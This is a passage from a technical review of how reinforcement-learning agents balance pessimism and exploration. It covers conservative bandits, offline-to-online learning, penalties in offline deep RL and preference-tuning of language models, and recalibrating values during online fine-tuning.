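| 178 | 0.30 | 26.7 | 533 |
| 400 | 0.40 | 20.0 | 400 |
| 711 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

At first the agent explores in one round out of ten. It then explores more often, because a rise in the new arm's lower bound also raises the value of its past pulls. After about 700 rounds the agent has made 533 default pulls, enough to cover the largest shortfall. It can play the new arm from then on, without anyone having to set the time of the switch in advance.

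A bad alternative holds the agent back for much longer. If the new arm's average reward is 0.4, it takes about 1,600 pulls for its upper bound to fall below 0.5, and the agent needs about 4,800 default pulls to be allowed that many. But the total loss is only about 160, because the default is the better arm here and playing it loses nothing.

In general, the safety requirement adds a term of order K/(τμ₀) to the regret of ordinary UCB, ignoring logarithmic factors, where K is the number of alternatives. Cutting the permitted loss from 10 per cent to 1 per cent makes this term ten times as large. Wu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid added regret of this order in the worst case. The term doesn't grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so it matters less in longer runs. A cruder method, which builds up the whole surplus before exploring, multiplies the worst-case regret by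 about 1/(τμ₀), or 20 in this example.

In simulations where one arm had a reward of 0.6 and three had 0.4, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as UCB. In the experiments in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), plain UCB explored heavily at the start and could fall far below the minimum performance set by the constraint, while the conservative algorithms never did.

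### Two standards of comparison

Conservative UCB assumes a default arm that someone already trusts. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, use logged data to provide the safe choice instead. Their agent starts with m_i records of each of K arms, m in all, and then acts for T rounds. They measure its loss in two ways:

- Regret against the best arm is Tμ* minus the total expected reward of the arms the agent plays, where μ* is the mean of the best arm.
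- Regret against the logging policy replaces μ* with μ₀, the average value of the arms in the data weighted by their counts. It is negative if the agent improves on past practice.

The table gives the worst-case regret over all rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms. m_min is the smallest count, and Σ√m_i is the sum of the square roots of the counts. An entry larger than T means only that the agent could lose the full range of rewards in every round.

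| Rounds | UCB, best arm | LCB, best arm | UCB, logging policy | LCB, logging policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 1/√m_min | 1/√m_min | 1/√m_min | Σ√m_i / m |
| T = m | √(Km) | m/√m_min | √(Km) | Σ√m_i |
| T much larger than m | √(KT) | T/√m_min | √(KT) | TΣ√m_i / m |

Xiao and colleagues found that, for a single round, the two algorithms have the same worst case against the best arm. The algorithms can differ greatly when compared with the logging policy. With 9,999 records of one arm and one record of another, the entry is 1 for UCB and about 0.01 for LCB. UCB is likely to choose the arm with one record, and there is no later round in which to use the result.

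LCB's small loss has a simple explanation. The highest lower bound among the arms is at least as high as the average lower bound over the records. That average lies below μ₀ by at most β, which is twice the penalty averaged over the records:

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i \sqrt{m_i}}{m}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{K}{\delta}}$$

If its bounds hold, LCB therefore loses at most β a round against the logging policy, but it may lose that much in every round because it never explores. UCB's total loss grows only as √T, so UCB does better in a long enough run. The last two columns give upper bounds, which can be loose. For example, when the data are evenly spread, the known lower bound on UCB's loss against the logging policy is zero.

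Setting the two long-run entries for the logging policy equal gives a rough estimate of when UCB's guarantee overtakes LCB's. If the m records are spread evenly over s of the K arms, the crossover comes at about Km/s rounds. With 20 arms and 2,000 records, this can justify pessimism for about 2,000 rounds if the records cover all the arms, 4,000 if they cover ten, and 40,000 if they all come from one.

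### A budget that borrows from later rounds

Sentenac and colleagues combine the two algorithms in one they call OTO, for offline-to-online. Like Conservative UCB, it keeps a budget that decides when to explore, but it falls back on the LCB arm instead of a fixed default. It measures its performance against

$$\gamma = L^{*} - \alpha\beta$$

where L* is the highest lower bound at the start, and α is now a tuning parameter of zero or more. OTO's lower bounds never fall, because it keeps the highest value that each has reached. The LCB arm is therefore always worth at least αβ more than γ, if the bounds hold.

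In round t, let u be the arm with the highest upper bound. The budget is

$$B(t) = \sum_i N_i(L_i-\gamma) + (L_u-\gamma) + (M+T-t)\,\alpha\beta$$

where L_i is the current lower bound of arm i, N_i is the number of times OTO has played that arm in order to explore, and M is the number of times it has played the LCB arm. The first term values past exploration, and the second values the proposed pull. The third counts a surplus of αβ for each past LCB round and for each round still to come. OTO plays arm u if the budget is positive and the LCB arm otherwise.

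Conservative UCB has to build up surplus reward before it explores. Because OTO counts future rounds, it can explore at once and make up the loss later by playing safe. Exploring early is sensible because it leaves the agent more rounds in which to use what it learns.

In one experiment, K is 20, α is 0.2 and the 2,000 records are split evenly among ten arms with mean rewards of 0.5. Rewards cannot be negative, so suppose the agent treats a negative lower bound as zero. The initial credit then covers about 45 pulls of untried arms if T is 200, and about 600 if T is 2,000. An arm with a mean reward of 0.75 needs about 30 pulls before its lower bound rises above γ, after which further pulls of it add to the budget.

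If the agent doesn't know the horizon, it starts with a guess of two rounds and doubles the guess whenever it runs out. Each doubling adds credit and starts another short period of exploration.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem bounds both kinds of regret, with probability at least 1 − 2Tδ. When the horizon is known, the regret against the logging policy is at most

$$T(1+\alpha)\beta$$

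and the regret against the best arm is at most

$$\sum_i \Delta_i\left(\frac{4\ln(K/\delta)}{\Delta_i^2}-m_i\right)_+ + \frac{12K\ln(K/\delta)}{\alpha\beta} + K$$

where the subscript + means that negative values count as zero, and arms with no gap drop out of the sum. The first term is like UCB's own regret, less the exploration that the logged data make unnecessary. The second is the price of the budget.

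The parameter α sets how much the agent may give up to explore. At α = 0.2, the guarantee against the logging policy is 20 per cent weaker than LCB's. At α = 0, OTO never explores and is the same as LCB. A larger α brings it closer to UCB and reduces what the agent loses by keeping to the budget. If the horizon is unknown, the guarantee weakens by a factor of 1 + 2α instead of 1 + α.

The guarantee against the logging policy may not hold if the run ends early. The theorem as printed extends it to every round before T, but the proof supports it only at round T. Before then, the agent may fall short of the guarantee by up to (T − t)αβ, which later rounds are meant to make up. A company that planned for 100,000 rounds but stopped after 1,000 could have lost reward to exploration and gained little from it. Conservative UCB avoids this problem because its constraint applies in every round.

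The theorem describes how the losses grow, but its constants are too large for it to be very informative about runs of ordinary length. In the 2,000-round experiment, the budget term in the bound is about 51,000 on its own, more than 25 times the largest possible loss. The evidence for OTO at this scale therefore comes from the experiments.

### The same data can call for different schedules

Sentenac and colleagues simulated two problems with the logged counts just described. In the first, the ten untried arms each pay 0.25, so the logged arms are the best ones. In the second, one of the untried arms pays 0.75 instead. They ran each problem 200 times and plotted the regret. The approximate losses below come from a calculation that uses their confidence bounds and ignores chance variation.

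| Best arm | Rounds | LCB's regret | UCB's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the data | 200 | 0 | 50 |
| In the data | 2,000 | 0 | 130 |
| Untried | 200 | 50 | 52 |
| Untried | 2,000 | 500 | 125 |

These figures agree with the reported ranking in all four cases. OTO began by exploring in every case. In the first three, its budget ran out and it played the LCB arm from then on. In the last, it found the good arm before the budget ran out and never went back to LCB. With an unknown horizon it did somewhat worse in that last case, because it fell back on LCB early on, while its guesses of the horizon were short.

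The two problems look identical at the start, with the same number of records, the same spread and the same average rewards, but the agent should stay pessimistic permanently in the first and explore in the second if it has more than about 200 rounds left. No formula based on the logged data alone can set the right level of pessimism in both. The agent has to give up some reward to find out which problem it faces, and how much it should give up depends on how many rounds remain.

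This also means pessimism need not fall steadily as experience grows. With a known horizon, OTO explores first and may become more pessimistic later, even though it has more data by then. A schedule that starts cautious and relaxes with time would get this order wrong. Such a schedule makes more sense when the agent doesn't know how long it will run or must stay above a minimum throughout.

In a second set of experiments, Sentenac and colleagues used a more realistic problem, choosing among models that predict which advertisements people will click on. They trained a first model on records that the advertising company Avazu released in 2014 and let it choose among ten advertisements 30,000 times. They then trained six new models on the results. Each model counted as an arm, and all the logged data came from the first model.

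Picking a model by its prediction error on held-out logged data worked badly. One of the new models had the lowest error on that data, 0.566 against 0.666 for the first model. On an unbiased sample, the new model's error was 0.640 and the first model's was 0.394. The logged data contained only advertisements that the first model had chosen, so they were a poor guide to how a different model would perform.

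One case included a stronger model trained on unbiased data, so the first model was not the best. LCB then earned more over 3,000 rounds, and UCB earned more over 300,000. This fits the rough crossover of Km/s, which is 210,000 rounds for seven arms and 30,000 records of one of them. When the first model was the best available, LCB earned more at both horizons, though its lead was narrower at the longer one. With α at 0.3 or 1, OTO came close to the better of the two in every case, and at α = 5 it behaved more like UCB. The choice of α therefore matters, but a fairly wide range of values works.

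### Extensions to linear bandits and MDPs

Listing every arm separately becomes impractical when there are many. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) extends the method to arms described by d features, with rewards linear in those features. The regret then depends on d instead of the number of arms.

The algorithm's budget includes no credit for future rounds, so the agent has to build up a surplus before it explores. In simulations with 100 actions, 20 features and 100 records of ten inferior actions, the algorithm stayed close to LCB over 1,000 rounds. Over 8,000 rounds, it eventually explored and its regret levelled off like UCB's, while LCB's regret kept rising linearly. When the data included the best action, LCB had the lowest regret, close to zero. These results are averages over only five runs.

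Chandak and colleagues note two limits of their analysis. It assumes that the logged counts were fixed in advance, so it doesn't apply to data collected by a policy that was still learning. Their guarantee relative to the logged average also depends on the total number of records and doesn't account for how well they cover the actions.

MDPs are harder than bandits because exploration can change what the baseline policy earns afterwards. Pulling the default arm in a bandit adds the same expected reward whatever the agent did before, but an exploratory action in an MDP may leave the agent in a bad state, where the baseline policy also does poorly for some time. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that no algorithm can guarantee that its actual total reward never falls below the baseline's expected total. Even the baseline would sometimes fall short, since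 its reward over a limited period can differ a good deal from its long-run average.

The right balance also depends on whether the agent will face the same task that produced the data. In experiments with neural networks, *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the most pessimistic policy did best on the original task and the most optimistic one did best on a changed task. For bandits, *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) studies arms whose logged and current rewards may have different averages. When the averages differ, adding the number of logged rewards to the number of new ones can make the penalty far too small.

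Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, question whether the offline stage should be pessimistic at all in such cases. In a linear mixture MDP, the transition probabilities are a weighted combination of known functions, and the agent has to learn the weights. Their agent keeps one estimate from new data alone and another that also uses the old data, and uses whichever is more reliable. Their bound on its regret is never worse than the bound for learning from new data alone, and is better if the old data cover enough and the environment has changed little. The method needs a known limit on how much the environment has changed.

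They also found that the old data were more useful when the offline stage was designed to give accurate estimates rather than pessimistic ones. This is consistent with the case for LCB in a single choice. Their agent explores optimistically over many further episodes, so it can correct an offline estimate that was too high.

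## Evidence from offline reinforcement learning with neural networks

Visit counts are of little use to an agent that controls a robot, so it needs another way to judge how much to trust its neural network's estimates. Common substitutes are disagreement between networks, the estimated error of a learned model, and a direct penalty on the values of actions that are rare in the data. They differ in whether the penalty shrinks automatically as the dataset grows or stays at a level set by a tuned coefficient.

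### Disagreement between networks

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train several networks to estimate the same action values. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and to disagree where data are scarce. In a small test with ten networks and 60 data points, the disagreement rose smoothly with distance from the points. Each network k learns from the target

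$$r + \gamma\left[Q^k(s',a') - \beta_{\text{in}}\,U(s',a')\right]$$

where U is the standard deviation of the networks' estimates. In a linear MDP, this disagreement gives a valid penalty of the kind that Jin and colleagues use. It then falls roughly as 1/√n while the coefficient β_in stays fixed. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and they can agree with each other and still be wrong.

This penalty wasn't enough in practice, because training on logged actions does little to restrain the estimates for other actions. The algorithm therefore also samples actions from its current policy and trains each network towards its own estimate minus β_ood·U. β_ood starts large and falls during training, on the grounds that the value and uncertainty estimates become more accurate. Lowering it may also help because the target is always below the current estimate, so each training step can push the value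 of an unlogged action down further as long as the networks disagree about it. With a constant coefficient, the total amount subtracted would depend partly on how long training lasts.

Dropout measures disagreement with less computation than an ensemble of separate networks. It randomly switches off parts of a single network and measures how much the output varies. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021) point out in *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this variation does not narrow as observations accumulate. In their tests, dropout did worse than an ensemble.

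### Errors in a learned model

Other methods learn a model of the environment and train the policy on simulated experience. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the simulated reward with

$$r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where u(s, a) is an upper bound on the model's error about the next state. If the bound is valid, the policy's return in the penalised model is at most its true return. The loss against any other policy is at most 2λ times the total error the model makes along that policy's path, with the same factor of two as in the two-action proof.

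In theory this penalty needs no schedule, because it falls as the model improves. But the theoretical value of λ is very large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, λ is 99. A model that misplaces 1 per cent of the next state's probability then incurs a penalty of 0.99, almost the maximum reward for a step. Practical versions tune λ instead.

They also replace u with an estimate, and the choice of estimate affects how the penalty changes as data accumulate. MOPO uses the spread that the model predicts for the next state. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original work tried only the largest such prediction in the ensemble. This spread includes randomness in the environment, which more data can't remove. The penalty can fall close to zero in a simulator with almost no randomness,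 but for a drone in gusty wind it would level off at a value that depends on the wind. Disagreement between the models' average predictions doesn't have this problem, and later work tried penalties based on it.

Penalties of this type have also worked outside simulators. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) describes a version for real robots that penalises simulated steps with high epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from lack of knowledge).

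### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid estimating uncertainty. Their method, CQL, adds a term to the training loss that pushes down the values of actions the current policy prefers and pushes up the values of logged actions. If the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the result of each update:

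$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes the action, and π_β(a|s) is the action's share of the records in that state.

The penalty depends on the action's share of the data, not its count. If the policy always takes an action that makes up 1 per cent of the records, the penalty is 99α, whether that 1 per cent is one record or ten thousand.

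Kumar and colleagues show that the smallest α that guarantees a lower bound on the policy's value falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of records for a state. An α that is just large enough at 1,000 records per state is therefore ten times as large as it needs to be at 100,000. A single α also has to be large enough for the least-visited state. If one state has 25 records and another has 10,000, and the policy departs equally far from the data in both, the first needs an α 20 times as large.

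The table summarises what happens to each penalty if more data arrive in the same proportions and nobody changes the coefficient.

| Penalty | Effect of more data |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between networks | Falls if the networks come to agree |
| True model error | Falls with the error |
| Spread predicted by the model | Falls to the level of chance in the environment |
| CQL | Does not change if the policy stays the same |

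### Experiments that vary the data

The distinction between penalties that shrink with data and penalties that persist goes back at least to *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020). The paper compares an uncertainty-based penalty with a "proximal" one, which depends only on how far the policy departs from the logged actions. It shows that an uncertainty penalty becomes a proximal penalty if every action is treated as completely unknown. Data can't reduce the proximal penalty, because it is computed as if the agent had learned nothing.

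One experiment in a small grid world used datasets ranging from one transition to 200,000. The policy that collected the data acted at random half the time and optimally otherwise. As the data grew, the agent with the uncertainty penalty and an agent with no penalty both approached the best possible performance. The proximal agent did somewhat better than plain imitation but stopped short of the optimum. The proximal penalty is also hard to set, because at a discount factor of 0.99, a coefficient of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 already makes the agent imitate the data exactly.

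Another grid-world experiment fixed the dataset at 2,000 transitions and varied the logging policy from random to optimal. The agent without a penalty did well on varied data and badly on data from a nearly deterministic policy, which leaves many actions untried. The same pattern appeared with neural networks trained on 500,000 transitions from simplified Atari games. The pessimistic agent copied a good logging policy and improved on a more exploratory one. The exception was Freeway, where the pessimistic agent barely improved on imitation even though the agent without a penalty was nearly optimal on moderately random data.

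CQL's performance also depends on the mix of data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combined expert and random data for two simulated walking robots and found that CQL performed worse as the random share rose. The penalty formula predicts this, because adding random records makes expert actions a smaller share of the data, which increases the penalty for choosing those actions. However, if the total size stayed the same, the data also contained fewer expert records, which would have left any method with less to learn from.

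More recent experiments have compared methods across dataset sizes. *Less is More* (2026) proposes a regulariser for datasets of 10,000 samples or fewer and tests whether it harms performance on larger ones. Agents trained with it earned the highest returns on most robot-hand tasks, and their returns kept improving as the datasets grew. This is evidence that a method designed for scarce data need not limit performance when data are plentiful. But comparing whole methods doesn't show how the best coefficient for any one of them changes with n.

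### Choosing the coefficient without trials

*Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) argues that no single coefficient suits every task or every stage of training. Some tasks need a strong pull towards the data to prevent overestimation, while in others a strong pull blocks useful changes. *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) makes the coefficient depend on how close the policy's action is to the data. The coefficient is almost zero for an action well inside the dataset's distribution and rises towards a preset maximum for one far outside. This is more precise than a global constant, but closeness is not a count of samples, so an action in the middle of the data can still have a noisy value estimate. Someone also has to choose the maximum.

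Theory offers a tolerance that does fall with the number of records. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep every value function that is consistent with the data to within a tolerance ε, and judge each policy by the lowest value that any of these functions gives its starting state. They set

$$\varepsilon = \frac{139\,V_{\max}^2\ln(|F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n} + 39\,\varepsilon_F$$

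where V_max is the largest possible value, |F| and |Π| are the numbers of value functions and policies under consideration, and ε_F allows for the case where none of the functions is exactly right. The tolerance applies to squared errors, so a rate of 1/n here corresponds to the familiar 1/√n for the errors themselves.

The constants make this formula impractical for large networks. If |F||Π|/δ is a million, the first term drops below V_max² only after about 1,900 records. For a network with a million parameters, the logarithm could be around a million, and more than 100 million records would be needed. The designer also has to know ε_F.

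Researchers usually tune the coefficient by running the learned policies in the real test environment. Ni and colleagues did this for their own method and describe it as common practice, including for the methods they compare against. Buckman and colleagues had objected to this practice in 2020 because an agent that can try out its policies is no longer learning offline. They also considered a coefficient that decays with the size of the dataset, but a principled decay would have to follow some measure of uncertainty, which the designer could then use directly.

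Benchmark scores therefore show how well a penalty can work with a good coefficient, but a hospital with only its own records could not count on doing as well. Zhou and colleagues replace the coefficient with a chosen probability, which avoids tuning if the posterior is reliable. Ni and colleagues suggest that future work could test each coefficient in simulated environments drawn from the learned posterior. This would need no real trials, but a mistake shared by all the simulated environments would affect both the choice of coefficient and the policy.

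### Annealing the pull towards the data

Deng and colleagues' algorithm, SCORE, reduces one kind of caution during training on a fixed dataset. It has two safeguards. The first is a penalty of β times the disagreement between five networks, and β stays constant. The second pulls the policy towards the logged actions. For a logged state s and action a, the policy maximises

$$\min_i Q_i(s,\pi(s)) - \lambda\,\lVert\pi(s)-a\rVert^2$$

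The algorithm multiplies λ by a decay factor, such as 0.98, at regular intervals. After 100 reductions, λ falls to 13 per cent of its starting value with a factor of 0.98 and to under 2 per cent with 0.96.

Offline training adds no new data, so something else must improve to justify relaxing the pull toward logged actions. Deng and colleagues' main reason is that the networks start out random, so their disagreement is at first a poor guide to what the dataset covers. The pull keeps the policy near logged actions while the networks learn to estimate values and uncertainty there. The disagreement penalty can then supply the pessimism instead. A second reason is that imitation gives the optimiser an easier problem to begin with.

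This is a better justification than the claim that a trained policy simply needs less pessimism, because SCORE keeps its other penalty at full strength. (*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* also leaves some protection in place. When its extra pessimism reaches zero, the method it is added to still constrains the policy to stay near the data.)

The convergence theorem for SCORE separates the two kinds of error. After K iterations, the bound on the loss is a term proportional to 1/√K plus

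$$2\sum_t \gamma^t\,E_{\pi^*}[U(s_t,a_t)]$$

More training reduces the first term, while the second depends only on the dataset. The theorem is limited because it covers only the best of the K policies and compares that policy with the optimum of a problem that still includes the pull towards the data.

The theorem is also a poor guide to how fast to relax. Its first term contains the factor 1 + α⁴/(1 − α)⁴, where α is the decay factor per iteration. The factor is 2 at α = 0.5, about 330,000 at 0.96 and 5.8 million at 0.98, so faster decay always gives a better bound. The theorem assumes that the uncertainty estimates are valid from the start, in which case the agent hardly needs the pull.

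Ablations, which remove or change one part of the method at a time, show what happens when the estimates aren't yet valid. They used D4RL benchmark datasets for two simulated robots, one that hops and one that walks. "Medium" data come from a single half-trained policy, and "medium-replay" data come from the many policies that preceded it.

- Without the pull, the estimated uncertainty on the hopper's medium data rose quickly and then swung between huge values. With the pull, it rose at first and then slowly declined.
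- On medium-replay data, decay factors of 0.96 and 0.98 worked about equally well. A constant pull settled early on a worse policy, because it kept the agent copying the bad policies along with the good.
- On medium data, 0.98 worked best. With 0.96 the agent improved just as quickly at first, then collapsed late in training.
- Removing the disagreement penalty made training unstable on the hopper's medium-replay data and caused a severe drop on the walker's.
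- Values of β from 0.1 to 0.5 gave similar results. At 2.0 the estimated values became extremely negative and performance was poor.

The collapse on medium data is the most informative result for a pessimism schedule, because it shows that step count alone can't determine when to reduce pessimism. The same number of training steps and the same decay factor were safe on varied data but unsafe on narrow data. A safer rule would check whether the uncertainty estimates had settled, and might never remove the pull completely if the data were narrow.

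### The case against explicit penalties

Ni and colleagues question whether the agent needs a penalty at all. The earlier bandit example showed how a Bayesian agent can try an unseen arm at test time, while a penalised agent never does. Their algorithm NEUBAY applies the idea to simulated robots:

1. Train an ensemble of 100 models of the environment, and treat it as an approximate posterior.
2. Start from a logged history, pick one model at random and simulate the future with that model throughout.
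3. Stop the simulation when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found anywhere in the dataset.
4. Train a policy with memory on the simulated and real data, without subtracting anything for uncertainty.

Memory allows the policy to work out during an episode which of the plausible environments it is in, and to adjust.

Without a penalty, NEUBAY relies mainly on long simulations to prevent overestimation. A value estimate made by simulating H steps is the sum of H simulated rewards plus γ^H times the network's estimate of everything afterwards. The network's estimate is the part most prone to overestimation, but at a discount factor of 0.99, its weight falls from 0.90 after 10 steps to 0.08 after 256. NEUBAY's simulations often ran for 64 to 512 steps. When the researchers lowered the cutoff from the highest disagreement in the data to the 90th percentile, the simulations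 became shorter and the average score on D4RL's walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5. Acting on less uncertain predictions would count as greater caution in most methods, but here it made overestimation much worse.

The results depended strongly on the type of data:

| Dataset type | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
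| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

NEUBAY set records on seven of the 33 datasets, though only three of these gains were statistically significant. It did not have the highest average on any benchmark. On the D4RL walking and running tasks, it scored 80.1, against 83.6 for the best competitor. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot navigates a maze, it scored 28.8, against 64.9 for the best other model-based method.

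Ni and colleagues also added penalties back, after dividing the disagreement by its average over the dataset, so with a coefficient of 1, a simulated step with average disagreement loses one unit of reward. The table gives average scores and omits a few Adroit and AntMaze tasks with scores of zero. NeoRL is a benchmark with narrower data, and Adroit involves a robot hand.

| Coefficient | D4RL walking and running | NeoRL | Adroit | AntMaze |
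|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

No single coefficient clearly beats zero, but the comparison favours zero because the other settings had already been tuned without a penalty. The averages also obscure large gains on particular datasets. A penalty raised the hopper's score from 54.2 to 105.8 on medium data and from 24.5 to 48.2 on random data. These two gains needed different coefficients, which are hard to tune offline because the learner can't run trials.

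It is also unclear how much of NEUBAY's performance comes from adapting at test time. Removing the policy's memory reduced the D4RL average from 80.1 to 75.8 and almost eliminated success on AntMaze, but the NeoRL score rose slightly, from 64.7 to 66.8. The method is also still cautious in other ways. It stops simulations where the models disagree, and Ni and colleagues, who tuned the share of real data in training for each dataset, describe a large share as a softened regulariser. Their evidence is therefore only against subtracting a penalty by default, and they suggest restoring penalties where safety is critical.

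The argument against penalties is stronger if the agent will keep learning. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an action with almost no probability after offline training may be hard to recover later, even if new experience would show it to be good. On this view, offline training should leave some probability on actions whose value is merely unknown.

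### Penalties for leaving a reference model

Language models that learn from human preferences face the same problem. People compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits a reward estimate to their choices. Training then raises the estimated reward while keeping the model close to a reference model, usually its own earlier version. The standard objective is

$$E_\pi[\hat r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

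This is a proximal penalty in Buckman and colleagues' sense. It depends on how far the model has moved, not on how many comparisons support the move.

The KL penalty also does little to stop the model from exploiting reward errors on rare responses. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r̂/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose β is 0.1 and all responses are equally good, but the reward estimate r̂ for one of them is too high by 2. If the reference model gives that response with probability one in a million, the trained model gives it 99.8 per cent of the time. The comparisons would hardly ever have included such a response, so the data would not have corrected the error.

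A chi-squared penalty is much stricter about rare responses. It replaces the KL divergence with

$$D(\pi) = \sum_y\frac{(\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

which is also the divergence that CQL's penalty comes to when averaged over the policy's actions. With the same β and the same error, the trained model gives the rare response only about 11 times as often as the reference model does, or roughly once in 90,000.

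The divergence also shows how β should depend on the number of comparisons. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward estimate on the reference model's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in a policy's estimated advantage over the reference is at most ε√D. For any positive β, this is no more than βD + ε²/(4β), so the penalty covers the error except for a constant. Following the same steps as in the two-action proof, the loss against a good policy π* is at most

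$$\varepsilon\sqrt{D^*} + \beta D^* + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}$$

where D* is the divergence of π* from the reference. The best choice is β = ε/(2√D*), which gives a loss of at most 2ε√D*. If ε falls as 1/√n, β should fall at the same rate.

Suppose 10,000 comparisons give ε = 0.2 and D* is 4, so the best β is 0.05. The table shows the bound on the loss under three schedules that start from this value.

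| Comparisons | β falls as 1/√n | β fixed | β falls as 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.008 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The two wrong schedules have the same bound for opposite reasons. A fixed β keeps the model too close to the reference, however good the reward estimate becomes. When β falls as 1/n, the penalty shrinks faster than the error in the reward estimate, so the model may still exploit that error.

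Chi-squared preference optimisation, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns directly from comparisons using a mixture of the chi-squared and KL penalties. Its guarantee has the same form, with one term proportional to β and another proportional to 1/(βn), where n is the number of comparisons. The number of comparisons therefore determines how fast β should fall, but its starting value depends on how far the best policy is from the reference, which the developer doesn't know.

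Later work on KL penalties reports faster rates, but the strength of the penalty changes the objective itself, as *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) points out in its study of decisions over several steps. One of the paper's guarantees contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the horizon. Making the penalty coefficient proportional to the square of the horizon controls that factor, but also moves the target closer to the reference policy. If the coefficient is large enough, the reference policy may already meet the required accuracy without any offline data.

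With a fixed KL coefficient β, a learner can therefore approach its target quickly and still fall short of the best policy. The remaining gap is at most β times the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference policy. If the best response has a probability of one in a thousand under the reference policy, this bound is 6.9β, and only a smaller β can reduce it.

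## Removing pessimism during online fine-tuning

An agent that has learned a policy offline often goes on to act in the environment and learn from the results, a stage called online fine-tuning. The agent can now test its estimates, so it needs less pessimism than before, but removing the penalty is difficult. The agent improves slowly while the penalty remains, but its performance can collapse if the designer drops it.

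*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) measured both problems on 11 simulated tasks involving mazes, robot arms and robot hands. Agents trained with conservative Q-learning (CQL) raised their average score from 42 to 71 out of 100 if they kept its penalty during fine-tuning, but fell to 29 if they dropped it. Results varied a lot between tasks. Agents without the penalty reached 98 on two medium-sized mazes, the same as agents that kept it, but ended at zero on two large mazes.

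Most of the remedies below date from 2021 to 2024, but the problem persists. *ANCHOR* found in November 2026 that CQL's penalty can limit final performance, and that training without the old data often makes performance drop sharply at the start.

### Why performance drops at the start

Suppose an agent's offline policy takes action A, which is worth 0.8. Another action, B, is worth 0.4. Pessimistic training has left the agent with estimates of 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, which are far too low but in the right order. Early in fine-tuning, the agent tries B at random, receives 0.4 and raises its estimate of B to 0.4. B now looks better than A, so the agent switches to B and earns 0.4 less than before each time it acts.

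The mistake comes from comparing an estimate that still contains a penalty with one that no longer does. A penalty based on visit counts would prevent this, because B would still have a large penalty after a single trial. Here B's penalty vanished much faster than the uncertainty about B shrank.

Keeping CQL's penalty doesn't prevent the mistake either. A robot rarely returns to exactly the same state, so a newly tried action is often the only one recorded in its state, and CQL's formula then gives it no penalty.

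In this example, one more trial of A would restore the right order. In a longer task, A's estimate depends on the estimates for later states, which are also too low, so the correction takes many updates. Nakamoto and colleagues saw this in a simulated pick-and-place task, where CQL's success rate recovered as its estimated values rose to their true scale.

### Calibrating the offline values

Cal-QL puts a floor under the estimates before fine-tuning begins. Where CQL pushes down the estimate Q(s, a) for actions that the current policy prefers, Cal-QL pushes down

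$$\max\left(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\right)$$

where V^μ(s) is the value of a reference policy, usually the logging policy. Once an estimate falls below the reference value, pushing it down further doesn't change the maximum, so the downward pressure stops. The reference value is easy to estimate, because the data contain the rewards that the logging policy went on to collect from each state.

If the logging policy earns 0.5 on average in the example above, A's estimate stays at about 0.5 or higher, and B can't overtake it with a reward of 0.4. (An action worth 0.6 still could.)

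Cal-QL raised the average score from 44 to 90. Its average regret during fine-tuning was 0.22 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible, compared with 0.41 for CQL with its penalty and 0.69 without. Nakamoto and colleagues explain the improvement by splitting the regret of the policy π_k in round k into two parts:

$$V^{*}-V^{\pi_k}=\left(V^{*}-\max_a Q\right)+\left(\max_a Q-V^{\pi_k}\right)$$

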